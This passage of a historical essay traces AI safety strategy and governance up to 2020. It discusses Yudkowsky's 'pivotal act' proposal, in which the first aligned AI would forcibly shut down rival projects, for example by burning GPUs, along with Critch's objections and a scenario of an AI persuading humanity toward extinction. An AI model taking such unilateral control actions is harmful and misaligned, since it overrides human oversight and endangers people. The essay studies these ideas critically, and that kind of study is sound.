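The comparison is imperfect, since the AIs of 2026 are general-purpose agents whose proofs people can read, and nobody has confined them in the way Yudkowsky imagined. They still show that the difficulty lies in stating the right theorem. If somebody could write down a theorem that meant "this AI will do what we intend", a machine might now prove it quickly, but nobody knows how to state one about the AI systems that companies build. If somebody worked that out, a theorem prover could become pivotal, so Yudkowsky's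 verdict depends on what else people know at the time.

A treaty that halts AI development is harder to classify because it need not use AI, though the definition doesn't exclude it. The same early list described a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case. In the card game, such a government is like a joker that stops the dealing. Yudkowsky called that kind of joker astronomically significant but not necessarily good, because it could also prevent anyone from ever drawing a red ace.

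The length of the halt matters less than whether anybody can use the time. A six-year pause would be pivotal if there were a plan that would succeed given six years. A halt that could last as long as necessary would be safer, because nobody would have to predict how long the research would take.

A treaty could therefore count as a pivotal act on Yudkowsky's own terms, because his definition doesn't specify whether engineers or diplomats must carry it out. The pivotal act became a technical plan because of a further belief that governments would not agree to anything strong enough. People can change their minds about that without changing the goal, as MIRI later did when it drafted a treaty of its own.

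### Critch's objections

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch wrote that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first company with an aligned AI should use it to shut down every other AI project by force. Others said similar things as a joke, and he couldn't always tell the difference. He agreed that AI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects continued after the first safe AI, one of them would probably build an unsafe AI. But he denied that the first company therefore had to stop them itself. Long before then, it could show alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who could help bring in regulation.

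Critch's more original argument was that the plan does harm even if nobody carries it out. A company that intends to attack its competitors has to hire people who are comfortable with that, and they will find it hard to cooperate with anyone outside. As the company grows, its staff will also begin to suspect one another. Critch imagined a chief executive wondering whether an employee might slip out with a thumb drive and use the AI against the company for their own idea of the greater good. Rivals will hear about the plan from people who change jobs. They will then have reason to fear for their property and even their safety, and to race harder to avoid being shut down. If the company does get a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to act before anybody can stop it.

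Critch thought humanity should develop an emergency means of disabling dangerous AI hardware, for use against an AI that has escaped or a country that is building one recklessly, but he objected to AI companies planning it. Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he described a "pivotal process" through which many institutions might reach the same end. Several states and companies could each build and install part of an "AI immune system", with a much more secure internet and devices that disable computers running rogue AI. He admitted that this would involve "a ton of coordination problems" and did not predict success, but he thought it safer to change the world piece by piece than all at once.

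Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounded less frightening only because Critch had described it so vaguely. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide when to disable one. Yudkowsky asked what would happen to countries that refused, and whether anyone could be sure the resulting world dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens. He said he had talked about burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary".

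This is a fair criticism of the example. A system that can disable any computer on Earth is dangerous whoever builds it, and false alarms in a foreign country could start a war. But it does not answer Critch's point about who should build it. States that negotiate a system together can demand safeguards and withdraw if they don't get them, while the rivals of a state or group acting unilaterally can do neither and may not learn of the plan until it is under way.

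In the discussion of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth complained instead that Critch had listed the problems with aiming for a unilateral act without comparing it with the alternative. Wentworth wanted to know which aim would reduce the chance of extinction more, and he thought a unilateral act far easier to achieve than a joint one. He compared the problem to gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. Governments had every reason to think about that research after the covid pandemic, but they have not agreed on a worldwide ban. On the EA Forum, another reader denied that supporters of pivotal acts were making a logical mistake. That reader said they were just much more pessimistic about convincing global institutions, and that to them, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan."

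Wentworth was right to ask for a comparison, but a proper one supports Critch more than Wentworth's remarks suggest. A unilateral plan helps only if the company that holds it gets to powerful AI first, has aligned it, and chooses well. The harm starts immediately, because the plan makes rivals more afraid and so worsens the race. If five companies each plan a pivotal act, all five do this harm, and at most one will ever carry out its plan.

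The choice also looks different from outside the leading companies. A reader on the EA Forum observed that urging unilateral action on laboratories one has little influence over might do the harm that such talk does without anyone being able to act on it. By 2022 most of the people having the argument were in this position, including MIRI, which had no prospect of building the first superintelligence.

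### Heroics and borrowed time

Some critics would drop the term "pivotal act" altogether. One argued on LessWrong that it encourages people to look for heroic deeds, when the safety of a complicated system usually comes from many modest precautions. Most of what keeps a nuclear power station safe is layers of protection that stop one failure from leading to another, although a station can need heroic firefighters, and a well-timed raid on the control room might have prevented the Chernobyl disaster. The critic also thought that pressures on AI developers, such as customers wanting systems that do as they are told, could put the world on a safer path without any single event that looked decisive at the time.

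The reply was that this describes how complex systems usually behave, so it couldn't be used to tell in advance if AI were the exception. Thinking about concrete acts feels more hopeless than thinking about gradual trends, but perhaps only because the difficulties of concrete acts are easier to see.

Both sides have a point, but they differ on whether people will be able to learn from early AI failures. Engineers learned to protect nuclear power stations partly from accidents that left most of the world unharmed. If AI also goes wrong in small ways first, people can add protections as they learn, and they have little reason to seek a single pivotal act. Such an act becomes tempting if they assume, as in a hard takeoff, that they could not recover from the first serious failure.

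A successful pivotal act might also gain less time than its planners expect. Removing every rival ends the race between projects, but the people left in charge may still hurry because they disagree about what to do with the future or fear losing control of it.

Suppose an AI permanently shuts down all other AI projects, then leaves the world's voters to choose the goals of a more powerful successor by a fixed deadline. Most of the candidate designs are excellent, but one would give people long and happy lives while gently persuading them to let humanity die out over a few dozen generations. This flaw would be obvious if anybody pointed it out. If nobody does so before the vote, the voters may choose that design without any rival laboratory having contributed to the mistake.

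## Why there was so little policy work before about 2016

Because the AI safety community expected one small team to solve the problem, it saw little need for legislators. Some members still wrote about governments before 2016, and several took regulation more seriously than Yudkowsky had in 2001. The belief that regulation was futile partly explains why they did so little policy work, but it explains less in later years.

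### A congressman asks about superintelligence

On 9 April 2003 the US House Science Committee held a hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology. The transcript, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (House Committee on Science, 2003), records that Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, asked about AI and wanted each witness to guess how many years nanotechnology would take to produce an intelligence beyond any known human's. Ray Kurzweil answered 26, the chemist Vicki Colvin 45, and Christine Peterson, the president of the Foresight Institute, 25 to 30. The political theorist Langdon Winner said "Actually, I hope never", and expected the public to be profoundly distressed when it learned that researchers were working towards a successor species.

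Peterson's written testimony made an argument about nanotechnology that Yudkowsky's readers would have recognised. She wrote that people in the field had considered delays and bans more than a decade earlier and rejected them as infeasible, because law-abiding countries that held back would hand the lead to others. But she also wanted arms control, and recommended a large, fast international project that all interested parties could watch, with a parallel project on verification. Peterson later became an adviser to Yudkowsky's institute.

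Members of the SL4 mailing list argued about the testimony. A month later Hibbard cited their discussion as evidence that people working towards the Singularity would resist regulation as interference with their research. His account is partisan, because he was campaigning for regulation, but he wrote it soon after the argument. He later made a similar complaint about the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped to start. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) objected that nobody on the programme would speak for regulation, and was puzzled that the organisers had left out James Hughes, the obvious person to do so.

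### Arms control for software

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, examined the usual objection to regulation. He noted that several authors wanted rules to slow AI down and leave more time for safety. Believers in the Singularity had replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such rules, and some of them pointed to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman considered how far that comparison holds.

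Two years later Shulman and Armstrong (2011) concluded that countries would gain more from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but that an AI treaty would be harder to agree on and enforce. When one more country gets the bomb, deterrence and alliances still protect the others. An AI able to start an intelligence explosion endangers every country at once, through an accident or because its owner becomes militarily dominant. If AI greatly speeds up research, a lead of a few months could put one country many generations of technology ahead. The first five nuclear powers each tested their first bomb three to eight years after the one before, so a lead of a few months would not be unusual.

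The main difficulty with an international agreement was verification. Shulman and Armstrong thought AI research needed only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor both throughout every participating country. A country that cheated in secret might become too powerful to punish. They still thought an agreement could be highly beneficial if it prevented a race, and suggested that early AI systems might help enforce it.

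### Strategy papers and a survey

Luke Muehlhauser became the institute's executive director in 2011 and soon started a series of posts on LessWrong called *AI Risk & Opportunity*. One instalment, in 2012, listed open questions about strategy and asked readers which three to five looked easiest to make progress on. Strategy research examines what would improve the odds of a good outcome, including what governments might do. Policy work goes further, because it requires working out what a particular government should do and then persuading somebody to do it.

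MIRI also published a long review of other people's proposals for responding to the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013) divided the proposals into actions by society, external constraints on an AGI, and safe internal design. The proposals for society ranged from doing nothing to giving up AGI research altogether.

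In the journal version of *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014) named regulation as one of the five most promising approaches for the medium term. For the long term, they favoured technical approaches, such as having an AGI learn what people value. They also recognised, as Turchin and colleagues did later, that making some AGIs safe is not enough.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, reached many more readers. Most of it is about what a superintelligence could do and how to control one, but the last two chapters are about strategy. Bostrom discussed which technologies to speed up or slow down, warned that rival teams would cut corners on safety, and recommended early international collaboration. He proposed a common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. A company could start by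 promising to share any annual profits above some enormous sum, such as a trillion dollars. For the near future he recommended more strategic analysis and building a community able to act on it, but he didn't draft a law or a treaty.

### The study of policy-makers

In 2013 MIRI asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to look at how governments had handled comparable problems. According to its *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, MIRI wanted to know how well to expect policy-makers to handle the invention of AGI, and what this implied about how much effort to spend on AGI risk rather than on other concerns.

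Muehlhauser and Sinick listed six features of AGI that a useful precedent should share:

1. It may become a major threat at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world may have very little experience of it by then.
3. A good outcome may require solving a difficult problem of global coordination.
4. People may have to start careful preparations long before the threat arrives.
5. The danger gives policy-makers strong incentives of their own to deal with it.
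6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

Sinick then compared past cases with the list.

| Case | What Sinick found | Use as a guide to AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change | Most of the harm falls on poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers have less personal reason to act | Limited |
| 2008 financial crisis | Powerful people were overconfident and neglected unlikely disasters, and some risks were no agency's job | A small reason for concern |
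| Geomagnetic storms | Estimates of expected losses run from $30 million to $30 billion a year | Too small to compare |
| Eradication of smallpox | Countries coordinated well, but against a disease they had known for millennia | Slight |
| Cuban missile crisis | Leaders made many poor decisions although they had every reason to avoid a nuclear war | Discouraging, but little more than a guess |
| Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Governments may have solved a global problem surprisingly quickly | Needs more study |
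| Cyberwarfare | Experts disagree about the nature and size of the risk | Needs more study |

The financial crisis impressed Sinick most. A recession hurts most businesses and workers, including many people in power, yet they failed to foresee and prevent this one. Sinick thought a bystander effect could also occur with AI. Somebody who believes AI will probably kill them has a reason to act even if nobody else does, but somebody who thinks the risk is small will leave it to others. The incentives in the fifth item therefore help only if policy-makers already believe in the danger.

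MIRI was open about the limits of this work, which it published after only a few cases to get feedback, and it drew no confident conclusions. Sinick's view of the financial crisis came from one book, by the former central banker Alan Blinder, and his notes on the ozone layer covered the first hundred pages of another. MIRI listed seven further topics for later, including nuclear proliferation and recombinant DNA. Recombinant DNA is probably a closer precedent than anything in the table, because biologists paused some experiments in 1974 and agreed on safety rules the next year, before anyone had been harmed. Muehlhauser continued to collect relevant passages from audiobooks in his spare time, but he didn't analyse them.

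The study also could not have shown whether policy work was worthwhile, because Sinick looked at how well policy-makers had done and not at how much outsiders had helped them or could have. If governments are likely to handle AGI badly, that may be a reason to leave them out of the plan or equally a reason to start advising them early.

### Why MIRI chose technical research in 2013

Muehlhauser had moved MIRI's focus from strategy to technical research at the beginning of 2013. The study came out later that year, so its findings can't have caused the change. Muehlhauser explained his reasons that October in a meeting with Holden Karnofsky, whose team at the charity evaluator GiveWell became Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he and two scientifically trained friends, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (who later co-founded Anthropic), kept telling one another that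 MIRI's strategy was bad.

In the transcript of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem of Friendly AI and that he didn't expect that to change, "so our mission: just go do it." He had never had much hope of handing safety results to an unrelated project that was about to destroy the world, because he thought a project had to design for safety from the start. MIRI was therefore gathering people to do the research themselves rather than to influence others.

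Muehlhauser said his reasons were more varied. He agreed that nobody else would make the technical progress. He also thought some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to build the systems, such as how many failed but nearly successful attempts at a Friendly AI would produce something worse than an AI that kills everyone to make paperclips. He said technical problems attracted more intelligent people, and he was starting a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence* to interest them in strategy. Academics also took more notice of technical work. Other groups had taken over much of what MIRI used to do, and he named the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught people to reason better.

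Regulation does not appear in this list. Most of the reasons are about what MIRI was good at and whom it could recruit. They are sensible reasons for one small organisation, but none of the groups Muehlhauser named specialised in advising governments about AI, and only the Oxford institute did much research on AI strategy. His point about learning from technical work also has limits, since researchers can study how inspectors might find large computers without a theory of Friendly AI.

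Steinhardt pointed out that the technical plan also required political work. He thought that the more technical work safety researchers do, the later in an AI's development the builders can add the results. A method that has to be there from the beginning takes the least technical work but much more outreach, because somebody has to persuade the builders to adopt it. Yudkowsky could avoid most of that outreach only if his own allies built the AI.

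### Futility, money and time

The belief that regulation would fail or do harm is well documented for the early years. Besides the arguments of 2001, Yudkowsky (2003) wrote in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that democracy has "known bugs" that would predictably be fatal in a Singularity. Shulman's description of the usual reply to regulators suggests that the belief was still common in 2009. By 2013, MIRI had published a survey that was open to regulation, and its director was explaining his priorities without saying that regulation was futile. The belief may still have guided people who no longer stated it, and Yudkowsky's remark about civilisation sounds like a shorter version of the old pessimism, but it had become one influence among several.

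Money was short. Peter Thiel's 2006 gift allowed the institute to grow, but it was still spending only around a million dollars a year in the early 2010s. In October 2013 three people, including the director, Muehlhauser, ran the administration and the workshops.

This explains why there was so little work of any kind, but not why policy got so small a share of it, since a paper about treaties costs no more than one about decision theory. Technical research had not used up the budget either. Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that MIRI had spent most of its history on strategy, community-building and rationality training. Yudkowsky's next task was to write down the open problems in Friendly AI. MIRI had had a technical plan for more than a decade, but had spent much of that time looking for people who could carry it out.

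Most people in the debate also expected a long wait. The guesses at the 2003 hearing fell between 2028 and 2048. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote of the next twenty to one hundred years, and Yudkowsky in 2013 spoke of a dangerous project "30 years from now". When one online reader of Shulman's ideas asked whether anybody was working on an international protocol, another replied that AI was progressing at a manageable pace, so there was little demand for elaborate ways to slow it down.

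A long wait for advanced AI should have favoured policy work. Yudkowsky said that a political movement needs decades, and he thought about three decades remained. The distance of the danger mattered more because of its effect on politicians. Shulman and Armstrong expected that it would be very hard to persuade them to give up large, immediate benefits because of a remote and unpredictable danger, and that a ban would need strong evidence of high risk in the near term. That was a good reason to delay a campaign, but researchers could still have worked out what a treaty should contain.

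### Reputation, skills and an audience

There is little evidence from before 2014 that safety advocates kept quiet about regulation to avoid alienating AI researchers. People often give this explanation, and it is prominent in later accounts, such as Katja Grace's from 2022. Muehlhauser wanted academics to take MIRI seriously, but he hoped to win them over with mathematics, which is different from fearing that talk of regulation would put them off. Yudkowsky's plan needed little goodwill from other AI projects, since he did not expect to influence them. The explanation makes more sense for the years after 2014, when many safety researchers worked in or alongside AI companies.

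The evidence that people risked ridicule is better. The briefing for the 2003 hearing noted that many experts had dismissed Bill Joy's warnings as science fiction, and Peterson told the committee that people often said the same of her work. Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican from California, worried that advisory panels would give a forum to "nuts". But the risk of ridicule did not stop Peterson from testifying, or an institute from holding an annual Singularity Summit.

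The institute withheld most of its technical work from 2005 to 2007, partly for fear of speeding up AI. The similar worry about policy work is that governments might hear that AI could win a war and start racing to build it. Shulman and Armstrong gave a reason for this worry when they argued that countries that took AI seriously would have strong incentives to push ahead, but they made that argument in public. The evidence that the worry kept others silent is mostly people's later recollections.

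The community's work suggests that it did little on policy partly because it lacked the skills, though nobody quoted here gave that reason at the time. When MIRI wanted to know how governments behave, it relied on Sinick's general reading rather than on a historian or a former official. Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that people have different relevant skills, and doubted that mathematicians had the best ones for the job. The community was partly responsible for the shortage, since the Summit's organisers had left out Hughes, a sociologist.

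Governments showed some interest, but very little. After the hearing, The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) reported a spirited debate about runaway nanorobots when the committee revised its nanotechnology bill. Sherman and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, were among the worried members. President George W. Bush signed the nanotechnology law that December, more than ten years before *Superintelligence* came out. The law requires the federal research programme to consider ethical and social concerns, including the possible development of AI that exceeds human capacity.

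Sherman (2007) continued to raise the issue in *Engineered Intelligence*, a speech whose text he updated in 2013. He called creating superhuman intelligence more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons. He said the experts at the hearing had agreed on a timeline of roughly 25 years, though only two of the four had. He wanted society to pause and decide whether to create a new intelligent species at all, and he called on the best minds in philosophy, science, ethics and theology to work on the question "Now."

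He was only one congressman, and in 2003 he had joked that his colleagues would forget the witnesses' forecasts within a decade, but he was asking for the kind of help this community could have given. He had urged DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop useful computers without self-awareness, or at least without "ambition", by which he meant a survival instinct and a desire to affect the world. He took comfort in the possibility that an intelligent machine might have no ambition, just as his washing machine does not mind being switched off. Shulman and Armstrong's paper gives the usual reason to doubt this, that power is useful for almost any goal, even to a machine without a survival instinct.

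## How AI governance became a field, 2015 to 2020

In January 2015 the leaders of several AI companies met the people who had been warning about superintelligence, and one guest soon gave $10 million for research. Over the next five years the AI safety community gained a governance programme at Oxford, a think tank in Washington and its own policy literature. Hardly any of this work proposed slowing AI down.

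### Puerto Rico and the first grants

The meeting took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind on the organising committee, along with senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. Yudkowsky and Vernor Vinge were on a panel about the intelligence explosion, and Bill Hibbard also attended.

Law was one of the conference's four themes. The session on it covered how to improve legislation to protect "the AI industry and consumers". The programme's example was self-driving cars, whose makers could expect 16,000 lawsuits even if the cars halved the 32,000 deaths on American roads each year. The session also covered criminal and military AI, but the programme did not mention limits on AI development in general.

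An open letter followed on 11 January. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had already signed it, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. CSER had helped to fund and organise the conference. The letter asked for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, a request that a company could support without changing its plans.

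Elon Musk's $10 million came a few days later. CSER (2015) reported that most of it was for technical research and the rest for work involving fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. To guide applicants, the Future of Life Institute circulated *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which asked, "What is the space of policies worth studying?" It also asked how to judge a policy, and suggested considering whether anyone could verify compliance and whether the policy would stifle desirable technology. Hibbard had offered answers to some of these questions in 2003.

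In July the Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and awarded them about $7 million, according to its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Bostrom received $1.5 million, about a fifth of the total, for a joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre to study the strategic implications of powerful AI and what policies might reduce the risks. A few other winners worked on related subjects. Peter Asaro studied who should be liable when an autonomous machine causes harm, and Seth Baum planned to model how people might build superintelligence, including what would happen if governments required safety measures.

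### Governments ask for advice

In July 2016, MIRI replied to a request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for comments for a report on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, mentions this reply in its account of a 2018 meeting. It also mentions comments that CSER and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sent to a committee of the British Parliament.

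The warnings about superintelligence had little visible effect. The White House report, published in October 2016, agreed with private-sector experts that these long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy. In 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, found it too early to say what the government should do about AGI. The Trump administration said it was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts" when it announced its own committee on AI.

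Governments were much more interested in developing AI than in restraining it. Canada, China, France, India, Japan and several other countries published national strategies, and Duettmann and colleagues noted that many of these aimed at national leadership in at least some part of the field. China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Anyone who hoped to advise these governments on avoiding a race therefore had to start with officials who wanted their own country to win.

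### Twelve aims for a policy

Bostrom had meanwhile begun to work out what a good policy on superintelligence would have to achieve. He wrote the first version of a paper on the question in 2016 with Carrick Flynn and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, and for a time its title was "Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI". *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018), the later version, assumed for the sake of argument that superintelligence might arrive this century.

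Bostrom and colleagues wanted conclusions that people with different politics could share, so they asked only how superintelligence should change the views a person already holds. If someone today gives economic equality an importance *X*, then in the circumstances *Y* that superintelligence would bring, they should give it a new importance *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*). A socialist and a libertarian start from different values of *X*, but the same function may move both in the same direction. Bostrom and colleagues compared this to a vector field, which assigns an arrow to every point in a space.

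Their clearest example is that giving everyone on Earth $40,000 a year would take only 5% of world output if the economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. People who oppose a basic income today because of its cost would then have much less reason to. A government that cared only slightly about the poor could end poverty, so the main task would be to ensure that those in power cared at all.

They ended up with twelve aims under four headings.

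| Heading | Aims |
| --- | --- |
| Efficiency | Fast progress towards safe superintelligence; AI safety; drastic measures to stabilise the world if these are needed to avert catastrophe; little chaos or conflict |
| Allocation | A share of the benefits for everyone exposed to the risk; some resources for any cheap and widely acceptable goal; continuity in who holds wealth and power |
| Population | No mistreatment of digital minds that can suffer; control over how many new minds people create |
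| Process | Wise and technically competent decisions; speed and decisiveness; laws and norms that can adapt |

This was the broadest account of the subject so far. It covered problems that would remain even if the engineers succeeded, which a strict technical solutionist would have left to the AI. For example, if digital minds had votes, one of them could copy itself a million times before an election.

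Policy aims that give only a direction cannot settle what to do when two of them conflict. One aim includes "speedy AI progress", partly because people alive today might otherwise die before superintelligence could extend their lives. Another, safety, may require delay. A rough calculation can help weigh the two. A little under 1% of the world's population dies each year. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay would still be worthwhile for people now alive if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a delay for a much smaller reduction.

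Bostrom and colleagues did not make this comparison. They mentioned slowing AI only in brackets, as an alternative to making decisions faster. They were open to extensive state power, since they thought averting a catastrophe might take intensive global surveillance or a singleton, but they left concrete proposals to further research.

### The Oxford programme and its agenda

By 2018 the Future of Humanity Institute had a small Governance of AI Program, led by Dafoe. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn gave it as their affiliation, and Duettmann and colleagues name four more people from it. One of the four, Jeffrey Ding, wrote a report that year on China's AI strategy. It described many agencies with different aims, correcting the common American picture of a single plan run from Beijing.

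Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) divided the field into three areas, which Perry and Uuk summarise in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (2019). The first, the technical landscape, covers what AI can do and how fast it might improve. The second, AI politics, covers how companies, governments and the public will behave. The third, ideal governance, covers what arrangements people would choose if they could cooperate.

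Perry and Uuk objected that this scheme did not cover how a proposal becomes law. A legislature can amend a bill until it no longer does what its authors wanted, and officials can then carry it out badly. They gave the example of Goertzel's AI Nanny, a worldwide surveillance system. Even if it were a good idea on paper, somebody would have to ask whether a parliament would pass it and whether the agency in charge would stick to its original purpose.

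### Principles, misuse and a charter

The Future of Life Institute held a second conference in January 2017, at Asilomar in California. The participants adopted 23 principles. One was that teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another repeated Bostrom's idea that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity. Thousands of people signed, and California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018. But nobody had the job of enforcing them, and they did not cover what a team should do if its rivals ignored them. When biologists met at Asilomar in 1975, by contrast, they agreed on specific precautions for particular kinds of recombinant DNA experiments, and the main American funder of their research soon made those precautions binding conditions for grants.

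In February 2018, 26 researchers from 14 organisations, including Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI, published a report on the deliberate misuse of AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered harm that people could do with AI within about five years, such as automating hacking, crashing drones into targets or spreading convincing fake videos. Its recommendations included closer cooperation between policy-makers and technical researchers, and reconsidering whether researchers should publish everything. Governments could understand these threats more easily than superintelligence, because they were extensions of crimes governments already dealt with.

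OpenAI published its charter two months later. The company was trying to build safe AGI itself, but it promised to stop competing and help if another safety-conscious project with good values came close to AGI first. As an example of being close, it gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise addressed the racing problem more directly than anything agreed at Asilomar, but it left every judgement to OpenAI, including whose values were good enough and how close a rival was. The charter also affected what OpenAI published. The company cited it in February 2019 when it temporarily withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2.

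### Great powers without their officials

The Foresight Institute, whose president had testified to Congress in 2003, devoted its 2018 strategy meeting to cooperation between great powers. About fifty people took part, including staff from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, MIRI and the Oxford institute. None is listed as a serving government official or as belonging to an institution in mainland China.

Duettmann and colleagues thought AGI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons or rockets, partly because companies stood to make money from it. Satellites can detect a launch site or an enrichment plant, but a dangerous AI project might look like a harmless one. They thought cheap, widely shared software and distributed computing were removing the need for "expensive server farms", so even small groups might eventually build AGI. They doubted anyone could reliably monitor all such groups.

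Their recommendations were correspondingly mild. Countries should first cooperate on lower-stakes matters, and their experts should get to know one another well enough to act quickly in a crisis. The report does describe stronger ideas, including a "Benevolent AGI Treaty" under the United Nations, with a task force to enforce safety rules. It also quotes an earlier suggestion that regulators might bar self-improving systems and advanced hardware, along with a warning that many limits on software would be harder to monitor than hardware.

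The pessimism about monitoring was already questionable in 2018. That May, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every three or four months. This suggested the most advanced projects would need more and more hardware, even if older methods became cheap. The report itself cites a 2017 survey by Baum that found only 45 projects aiming at AGI, few enough for an inspector to visit, and nearly all of them were in the United States or allied countries.

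### Conditions for whoever builds it

Most of these efforts shared the idea that, because somebody was going to build advanced AI, governance should give the builders time to be careful, good reasons to use the best safety methods, and rules for sharing the benefits. Dewey, who ran the AI programme at Open Philanthropy, framed this in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) as the question of what influential actors should do in different scenarios. He pointed out that money and effort spent on safety are not available for racing.

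This gave politics a larger role than Yudkowsky had given it in 2001, but it still left engineers to solve the decisive technical problem. Good conditions help only if careful builders can make the AI safe. If they can't, a well-run project that plans to share its profits generously ends in the same catastrophe as a reckless one.

Several beliefs made a slowdown look unattractive, one being that AI would do a great deal of good. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that he expected further progress to be positive on the whole, though he considered the risks serious enough to make them a major priority. He put the chance of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within twenty years at 10% or more. On those odds, a halt would have meant a large and certain loss for a doubtful benefit.

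The older fear of bad laws also survived in a milder form. Karnofsky worried that publicity about the risks had led to inaccurate press coverage, which could bring "premature and/or counterproductive regulation". Open Philanthropy had the same reservation about adding $1,186,000 to the 2015 grants, although it expected the grants to reduce the danger on balance. It saw the danger as a reason to proceed carefully, but did not adopt Yudkowsky's claim that regulation was bound to fail. Karnofsky wanted institutions with policy expertise to work out how governments should respond.

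By now the community also depended on AI companies. Company leaders helped to organise the community's conferences and signed its letters, and many safety researchers wanted to work with the companies or for them. It would have been awkward to ask these leaders to stop developing AI. It is hard to measure how much this mattered, because people who kept quiet for this reason had little cause to write it down.

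AI researchers supported a ban on something most of them did not want to build. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter against offensive autonomous weapons. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Facebook, according to the institute's *2015 a year in review*. So the field did not oppose bans in general. Most signatories could support a ban on certain weapons without giving up any of their own work, but a ban on advanced AI would have ended the work to which they had devoted their careers.

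### Whether governance was marginal until 2016

The usual date for the shift in attention is roughly right, but funding, people and ideas each followed a different course. Funding was uneven, as the largest grants show.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Main purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2015 | 37 teams chosen by the Future of Life Institute | About $7 million, including $1.5 million for Bostrom's centre | Mostly technical |
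| December 2015 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, led from Cambridge | £10 million | Effects of AI on society |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | About $5.6 million | Technical |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | Building safe AI, with a board seat for Open Philanthropy |
| 2018 | Future of Humanity Institute | Up to about £13 million | AI, biosecurity and long-term strategy |
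| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million | Policy |

The last of these grants was much larger. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years, or $11 million a year, to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which opened at Georgetown University in Washington in early 2019. Its head was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence services' research agency. Perry and Uuk cite estimates that total spending on AI risk at about that time was $9 million to $20 million. The centre mostly studied more immediate questions than superintelligence, such as America's competition with China and the supply of advanced chips. Officials were asking these questions, and the work on chips later became useful to people who wanted to restrict AI.

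Staff were harder to find than money. Dewey told an audience of effective altruists in 2017 that risks from the behaviour of governments and companies had "historically been less emphasized" in their community. He said Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field". For technical research, it could pay professors who already had suitable students. But no university department produced people who understood machine learning, international politics and the history of technology, so its policy grants were scattered and experimental. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* reports that the institute grew by a third that year, but it was hiring for technical safety and biosecurity as well as governance. Measured by funding and staff, governance was still a minor activity until at least 2018.

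Proposals for governing AI are older than the field. Perry and Uuk wrote that there had been "a modest amount of work" on policies to reduce AI risk, and they list several early proposals. Joy proposed a moratorium in 2000, Hibbard proposed a regulatory scheme in 2002, Hughes proposed another in 2007, and the lawyer Grant Wilson proposed a treaty in 2013. Most of the proposals from after 2015, as the field gained money and respectability, are milder and place fewer demands on AI developers. They include relying on the courts to make companies pay for harm, creating an international forum to set voluntary standards, and encouraging AI researchers to regulate themselves. Baum favoured encouraging self-regulation because he feared that researchers would look for ways around rules imposed from outside.

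Perry and Uuk did not propose a law either, and finished with more than thirty questions for other researchers. But they explained why it was risky to have so few proposals ready. Political scientists use the term "policy window" for the short period when the public sees a problem, the politics are favourable and somebody has a solution to offer. Bill Clinton campaigned on reforming American health care in 1992, but he failed to pass a bill and the window closed. If an alarming advance in AI had opened a window in 2019, legislators who asked governance researchers for a bill would have received principles, research agendas and a few treaty proposals that were years old.

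## How deep learning undermined the plan to build the right AI first

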